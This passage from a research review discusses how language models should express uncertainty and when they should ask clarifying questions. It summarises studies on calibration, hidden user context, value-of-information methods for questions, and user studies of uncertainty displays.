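This kind of calibration depends on the reader and the set of questions, much as the earlier kind depends on the grouping. If a model writes "probably" when it is right 70 per cent of the time, a reader who takes the word to mean 70 per cent is calibrated, but one who takes it to mean 90 per cent is overconfident. The readers in the experiment were also told to ignore what they already knew, whereas a doctor would use that knowledge.

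Later research has looked at how to attach confidence to individual statements and how to express it in words. *LoVeC* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to give each statement in a long text a numerical confidence score. Numbers avoid the ambiguity of "probably", but each score covers one statement, and a reader may need to combine several. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) starts from a calibrated confidence, looks up hedging phrases that match it, and has a model rewrite the answer with them. The researchers checked the result with a group of language models as readers, so it is less certain that people would interpret the phrases the same way.

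A model may have the right probability and still express it poorly in words. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) reports that a table of what people mean by phrases such as "very likely" only partly fits how language models use them. A mapping fitted to the models did better, but for GPT-4o its calibration error before further correction was 0.05 on GSM8K and 0.22 on a harder version of the same dataset, so the same phrases were not equally reliable on easy and hard problems. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), models that had to explain given likelihoods in words were mostly consistent in their choice of words but still poorly calibrated.

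The user study *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that the level of detail at which a system displays uncertainty affects how much people rely on its answers and how they check them. Two displays that place warnings differently could leave a doctor with the same probability for a diagnosis but lead the doctor to verify different claims.

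## What should a model convey when the purpose is not stated?

Suppose a user asks a model about phones, meaning land lines, and gets a good answer about mobile phones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this case in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to show that some errors can't be detected from the prompt and the response alone. Someone has to specify what an answer is for before a loss or a calibration test can be applied to it. In an ordinary chat, the user knows the purpose but often doesn't state it.

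Kalai and colleagues define errors by the prompt and response alone, so their theory does not cover the phone case. They suggest extending it with a hidden context, which the model does not see but which could enter the judging of errors. They leave the details open, but one way to write the idea down is to let $h$ be the hidden context and to set $c(y,h)$ to 1 if response $y$ is right in that context and 0 otherwise:

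$$\Pr(y \text{ suits the user} \mid x) = \sum_h p(h \mid x)\, c(y, h)$$

If 80 per cent of the people who send this prompt mean mobile phones, an accurate answer about mobile phones has an 80 per cent chance of suiting the user. Better knowledge of phones would not raise that figure. PROBAR would give that answer full marks because it is acceptable under one plausible reading.

The obvious remedy is to ask which phones the user means, but most tests discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine mark responses simply as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A guess that is right with probability $p$ then scores $p - (1-p)\,t/(1-t)$ on average, which is above zero only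 if $p$ exceeds $t$. With a threshold of 0.9, the guess about mobile phones would score −1 on average, so the model should say that it doesn't know. That would be an odd reply from a model that knows the answer for both kinds of phone, and the scheme has no separate score for asking which kind the user means.

### Can a conversation make uncertainty reducible?

Kalai and colleagues link hidden context to aleatoric uncertainty, the kind that more information would not remove. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* that the term "aleatoric" no longer works once a model can ask questions, and that researchers never agreed on what it meant.

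Suppose a learner has concluded that an event is either certain or impossible but cannot tell which. One school of thought measures epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining explanations disagree, so the learner's uncertainty is as high as it can be. Another measures it by how many explanations remain, so the learner has almost none, because only two of infinitely many explanations are left.

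Aleatoric uncertainty has a similar problem. If we fit a straight line to data that follow a curve, some error remains no matter how much data we collect. Some researchers call this error aleatoric because no straight line could do better, and others call it epistemic because a curve could. The two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so the estimates measured almost the same thing.

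Researchers could settle these disputes by choosing one definition, but conversations add another difficulty. If a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, the answer depends on which country the user has in mind. This uncertainty looks aleatoric because further training would not reduce it, but it also looks epistemic because asking the user could. If the user leaves without replying, it can no longer be reduced. Kirchhof and colleagues adopt a view that Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen proposed for engineering in 2009, that the two labels only record which uncertainties someone plans to reduce.

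This objection applies more strongly to the two terms than to measuring uncertainty. Once we specify what may change, we can still estimate how much uncertainty a user's reply, a web search or further training would remove, as Wang and Holmes did for additional examples. Kirchhof and colleagues themselves would keep the terms for uses such as choosing training data, as long as authors define them.

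They propose three lines of research to replace the division. The first treats underspecification as a source of uncertainty in its own right. The prompt may leave the task open (a message containing only "Berlin Wall" could be a request for a date, a summary or an essay plan), or it may omit context such as the country. The second is interactive learning, in which the model asks questions to improve its answer to the current request. The third is to express the remaining uncertainty in words instead of one number.

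### "70 per cent confident" or a date for each country

The first Harry Potter film opened on 16 November 2001 in Britain and the United States, on 22 November in Germany and on 5 December in France. A model could give the first date and add that it is 70 per cent confident, or it could give all the dates with their countries.

The number doesn't show why a model is uncertain. One model might have every date right but estimate that only 70 per cent of users mean Britain or the United States. Another might be sure that the user means Britain but only 70 per cent sure of the date. The first should ask the user, and the second should look the date up.

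A number can also be a poor guide for the person who reads it. The first model's 70 per cent may be perfectly calibrated over all users, but for someone in Paris who wants the French date, the chance that the answer is right is zero. That person knows which country they mean, and a list of dates lets them use that knowledge. This is the main advantage of words over a number when the user has the information the model is missing.

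Kirchhof and colleagues want a model to state the competing possibilities, which of them it finds more likely, why it is unsure and what would settle the matter. The list of possibilities should be as short as possible while still covering everything likely. It should also reflect the model's own uncertainty rather than repeat a list common in its training data.

*Diagnostic Uncertainty* (2025) offers a way to check this. If a model says it doesn't know how to find the length of side AB of a triangle, researchers can supply that information and see whether its answers improve. If they improve a lot, the model was uncertain about it. The researchers trained models on descriptions that passed this test. Accuracy was 8 per cent higher, and the entropy of the answers fell 20 per cent more, when they supplied what a trained model had named than when they supplied what a model had named after only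 being prompted. The same check could work for missing context. For example, we could tell the model that the user is in France and see whether its answers then agree with one another.

A single number is still useful because, as Kirchhof and colleagues accept, a program that rejects doubtful responses can apply a threshold to a number much more easily than it can interpret an explanation. A list of possibilities is practical only when it is short. "16 November in Britain, 5 December in France" is easy to read, but a list of weekend plans for Lisbon, with one for every kind of visitor, would be too long to be useful.

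### What models did when a detail was missing

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested how often five open-weight models ask, guess or explain. They took 142 factual questions and removed the main thing each one referred to. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They kept the original answer as the correct one, so the correct answer depended on a hidden context. The models were Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B.

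| Outcome, as a share of all prompts | Full question | Detail removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Request for clarification, or no answer | 1.7% | 33.7% |

When the detail was missing, the models asked or declined about a third of the time. When they did answer, 52.0 per cent of their answers were wrong, compared with 39.1 per cent for the full questions. These percentages cover different sets of questions, because the models did not answer some of the incomplete ones. But the effect also appears in the 469 cases where a model answered both versions. The model was right only on the full question in 97 of them, and only on the incomplete one in 20.

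"Wrong" here means that the answer did not fit the chief the researchers had in mind. A model that correctly named Sitting Bull's tribe would have been marked wrong, so the 52 per cent can include true statements. Users would have had little warning in either case, because only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or noted that context was missing. A hedge such as "I think" appeared in 27 per cent of wrong answers when the detail was missing and 22 per cent when it was not, a difference that could be due to chance.

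The models' answers may have included less than they would in an ordinary chat, because the instructions called for accurate and concise answers and the researchers used the lowest reasoning settings. The researchers also counted stated assumptions by searching for particular phrases, which could miss some. Still, the models responded with clarifying questions far more often than those in *Why Don't You Know?*, which hardly ever did. A phrase like "this chief" makes it obvious that information is missing, whereas a question that leaves out the country or the year seems complete.

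Both raters at first marked most requests for clarification as wrong answers, and their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85. Only a later check against the written rules revealed the mistake, and the team changed 247 labels.

### Does the model know more than one answer?

Before asking a clarifying question, a model needs a reason to think the reply would change its answer. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, point out that whether it has one depends on the model as well as the prompt. "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" has two answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows only the 2016 film has just one answer to give, so it has no reason to ask which film the user means.

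They call the set of all correct answers $\mathcal{W}(x)$ and the part of it that the model can give $\mathcal{M}(x)$:

$$\mathcal{M}(x) = \{\, y \in \mathcal{W}(x) : p(y \mid x) > 0 \,\}$$

In practice, an answer counts only if its probability is more than negligible. The size of $\mathcal{W}$ is the ambiguity in the world, and the size of $\mathcal{M}$ is the ambiguity for the model.

To estimate $\mathcal{M}$, they first define a clarification. It must have exactly one answer, which must also be a correct answer to the original question. Two clarifications count as the same if they lead to the same answer. For the Harry Potter question, "in Britain" and "in the United States" are the same clarification because the film opened on the same day in both.

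CircleClar has the model list possible answers and write a clarified question for each one. The model then answers each clarified question several times, and CircleClar keeps only the answers that recur reliably. If no answer remains, the model should decline to answer. If one remains, it should give that answer, and if several remain, it should ask for clarification.

Tang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 30B, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5. CircleClar recovered the models' answer sets best in seven of twelve comparisons. On 100 carefully checked questions, it found exactly the right set 54 times for GPT-5.4 mini. In most settings, it also chose better between answering, asking and declining than a model told to choose. The advantage shrank for the larger models, which could often list the plausible answers in one attempt.

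The rule works well for detecting when a choice exists, but it calls for a question every time. Someone who only wants to know whether the Harry Potter film came out before 2005 doesn't need to be asked which country they mean. The rule also doesn't account for how likely each reading is. A model with information about only the 2016 *Jungle Book* would name Scarlett Johansson without warning a user who grew up with the cartoon. Stating which film the answer refers to could avoid this.

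### What a clarifying question is worth

To decide whether a choice matters, we have to return to utility. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question $a$, given the conversation so far $h$, as the improvement that the reply $o$ would bring:

$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}\big[U(y) \mid h, a, o\big]\Big] - \max_y \mathbb{E}\big[U(y) \mid h\big]$$

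The first term is the expected utility of the best response after the reply, and the second is the expected utility of the best response now. Wang and Holmes proposed a measure of reducible uncertainty that has the same form, but with invented examples instead of a reply. In the phone example, suppose the right kind of phone has a utility of 1 and the wrong kind has 0. The best response has an expected utility of 0.8 now and 1 after a reply, so asking the question raises expected utility by 0.2.

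Other researchers value a question by how much it reduces entropy. *CLAIM* (2026) simulates a reply to each candidate question and picks the question after which the model's answers vary least. The two approaches can rank questions differently. Pranav M R and colleagues describe a user who wants a picture of a family at breakfast for a furniture catalogue. With eight equally likely breakfasts and two equally likely kinds of wood for the table, asking about the food removes 3 bits of uncertainty and asking about the wood removes 1. But the catalogue sells tables, so the question about wood is more useful.

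Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) compared the approaches directly in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Their method, REVOIR, has a model generate several guesses at what the user wants, simulate the user's replies and ask only if the expected benefit outweighs the burden of asking. On ambiguous factual questions with GPT-5.4 mini, versions based on entropy or information gain gave answers of similar quality but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In a simulated kitchen, REVOIR with Llama 3.1 70B satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of user preferences, such as non-dairy milk. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. The users in both tests were simulated, so we don't know whether REVOIR would predict real people's replies equally well.

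Answering first can require less user input than asking a question first. When simulated users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR with Llama 3.1 8B asked fewer questions and relied on corrections, and the total number of questions and corrections fell, while it rose with every other method.

The phone example shows how these drawbacks interact. The values in the next table are all invented, with a perfect answer worth 1. Asking first lowers the value by 0.10 because it takes the user time and effort, while covering both kinds of phone lowers it by 0.15 because the answer is longer. Answering about mobile phones and stating that assumption lowers it by only 0.02. A user who meant land lines can correct the assumption and end up with 0.70.

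| What the model does | 50% mean mobile phones | 80% do | 99% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about mobile phones without comment | 0.50 | 0.80 | **0.99** |
| Answers about mobile phones and says so | 0.84 | **0.92** | 0.98 |
| Covers both | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Asks first | **0.90** | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With these values, the model should ask if fewer than about 71 per cent of users mean mobile phones, and should guess without comment only if more than about 97 per cent do. In between, it should guess and state its assumption. The models in *Wrong with Confidence* did this in about 6 per cent of their answers to incomplete questions. But if the model acts instead of answering, for example by deleting files, a correction may come too late, so asking is worthwhile even when the model is fairly sure.

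### Learning to ask better questions

Telling a model to ask when necessary does not seem to be enough. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompted models either asked on every query or asked vague questions that did not recover the missing information. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort above its low setting did not consistently improve its answers. The model asked very few questions at higher effort, and they suspect that the extra reasoning went into composing the answer.

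Pranav M R and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to ask for missing information. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each and had a simulated user answer the model's questions. They rewarded the model according to the share of missing details that appeared in its final description. With one question per missing detail, the trained model recovered 78 per cent of them and the original model 28 per cent. Without any questions, both recovered about 14 per cent, so the training improved the model's questions rather than its guesses.

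The better questions were 22 to 37 words longer on average. When the model could decide how many questions to ask, it stopped too early, which lowered its recovery by 7 to 13 percentage points. The reward also counted every detail equally, so the model learned to find missing details in general, but nothing in its training would teach it which details matter for a given purpose, such as the right table for a furniture catalogue.

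Users also can't always answer a model's questions. A patient may not remember which of two medicines they took, and someone reporting a software bug may not know which version they are running. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model for software tasks that weighs how relevant a question is and whether the user is likely to know the answer. The model matched GPT-5's success rate with an average of 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1. Kirchhof and colleagues add that people differ in how much help they need to say what they want. A computer scientist may specify a function completely in one message, while a young student may need several questions.

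### From intention to interpretation

Clarifying questions deal with what happens before the model answers, but uncertainty can also arise afterwards, when somebody reads the response. Herbold and Lemmerich describe the whole process as a chain. A person with an intention $i$ writes a prompt $x$, the model generates a response $y$, and a reader forms an interpretation $z$:

$$p(x, y, z \mid i) = p(x \mid i)\; p(y \mid x)\; p(z \mid x, y)$$

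Someone who wants to know the capital of Scotland might write a full question or just "capital scotland". This is prompting uncertainty. The model may then answer in different words or name a different city, which is decoding uncertainty. Readers may also interpret the same answer differently, which is interpretation uncertainty. Herbold and Lemmerich represent all the possible paths as a tree, with a filter that selects the branches to study, such as all responses to one fixed prompt, and an objective that defines which differences between them count. They show that entropy over strings, semantic entropy and kernel language entropy are special cases with different objectives. They recommend sorting responses into classes for tasks with well-separated answers, and using degrees of similarity for essays and summaries.

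They found that researchers had paid little formal attention to the last step, although it can shrink or enlarge the uncertainty from the earlier steps. The uncertainty shrank for the person who asked about the Berlin Wall with the Soviet Union in mind, because they would have drawn the same conclusion from any of the ten answers. It grows if a model always answers "probably Sucre" and half of its readers rely on this while the other half check. Readers' actions then have an entropy of 1 bit, even though the response never varies.

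The chain runs forward from an intention. A model that receives an underspecified prompt has to work backwards, which Bayes' rule describes:

$$p(i \mid x) \propto p(x \mid i)\,p(i)$$

Suppose pupils and visitors ask about the capital of Bolivia equally often. Visitors write "capital of Bolivia" 80 per cent of the time, while pupils write it only 40 per cent and otherwise write "constitutional capital". Two-thirds of the people who write "capital of Bolivia" are then visitors, so "La Paz" is the better guess. To calculate this, we need to know who uses the system and how they phrase their questions, which we can't learn from how often the model answers "La Paz".

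Users sometimes hint at their purpose by saying who they are. In a separate part of their study, Sadi and colleagues asked the five models the same 50 medical questions with different introductions. The models wrote more when the user stated a role, averaging 259 words for a patient and 268 for a physician, compared with 188 for an anonymous user. The difference between patient and physician could be due to chance. The researchers measured only length, so the answers may have differed in other ways.

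### Does the uncertainty help people decide?

If uncertainty depends on how people interpret a response, the most direct way to test a measure of uncertainty is to see what people do with the response. *From Calibration to Collaboration* (Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should make this the main test. It proposes comparing people who get a model's advice with a measure of uncertainty, people who get the advice alone, and people who get no advice. The measure is useful if the first group makes the best decisions.

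A review of 40 methods for measuring uncertainty examined the 22 benchmarks used to evaluate at least two of them. Fifteen of the benchmarks were multiple-choice or had a fixed set of categories. Only two involved a realistic task, realistic questions and some difficulty for people, and in the reviewers' assessment none involved decisions that could cause harm. One benchmark, AmbigQA, was alone in deliberately including questions with several answers. By contrast, factual questions made up just 6.3 per cent of the requests in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Good results on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how well a method handles the requests in which users most often leave their purpose unstated.

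Devic and colleagues also question calibration as a goal. They cite work by Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) in which people performed better with advice whose confidence was not calibrated. This could happen if people discount advice. Someone who treats 80 per cent as 65 may end up closer to 80 if the model states 95. But the same exaggeration would mislead a person who takes the number literally, and it would distort the archivist's calculation of whether a date is worth checking. Most of the studies they cite concern older systems that predict a single outcome, and people may react differently to a chatbot that explains itself.

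Devic and colleagues warn that a field can spend years improving the wrong thing. This is their answer to critics who could say that simple benchmarks lay the groundwork and that studies with people are slow and expensive. They give two examples. Research on explaining AI decisions began with technical measures, and later studies found that explanations sometimes made people's decisions worse. A tool for detecting sepsis worked poorly in hospitals, where doctors and nurses trusted it so little that they tried to keep it out of their decisions.

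Their argument is convincing for measures meant for people. A program that discards doubtful responses needs only a good ranking, so the usual tests suit it. A study with people also cannot entirely replace those tests. If decisions don't improve, the cause may be the score, the way the system displays it or the users' habits, and finding out which requires separate tests.

Pranav M R and colleagues show that a study of this kind is feasible. In 456 sessions, they had 76 people try to recreate photographs with an image generator. Each participant wrote a request and then answered the model's questions for as long as they liked. Participants got significantly closer to the photograph with the trained model than with the original model, with fewer questions and in less time. The researchers could measure this because they had chosen the goal and shown it to the participants. Many people who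 ask for a picture, a story or a plan for the weekend don't have such a specific result in mind. Answering questions may help them decide what they want, as well as giving the model that information.
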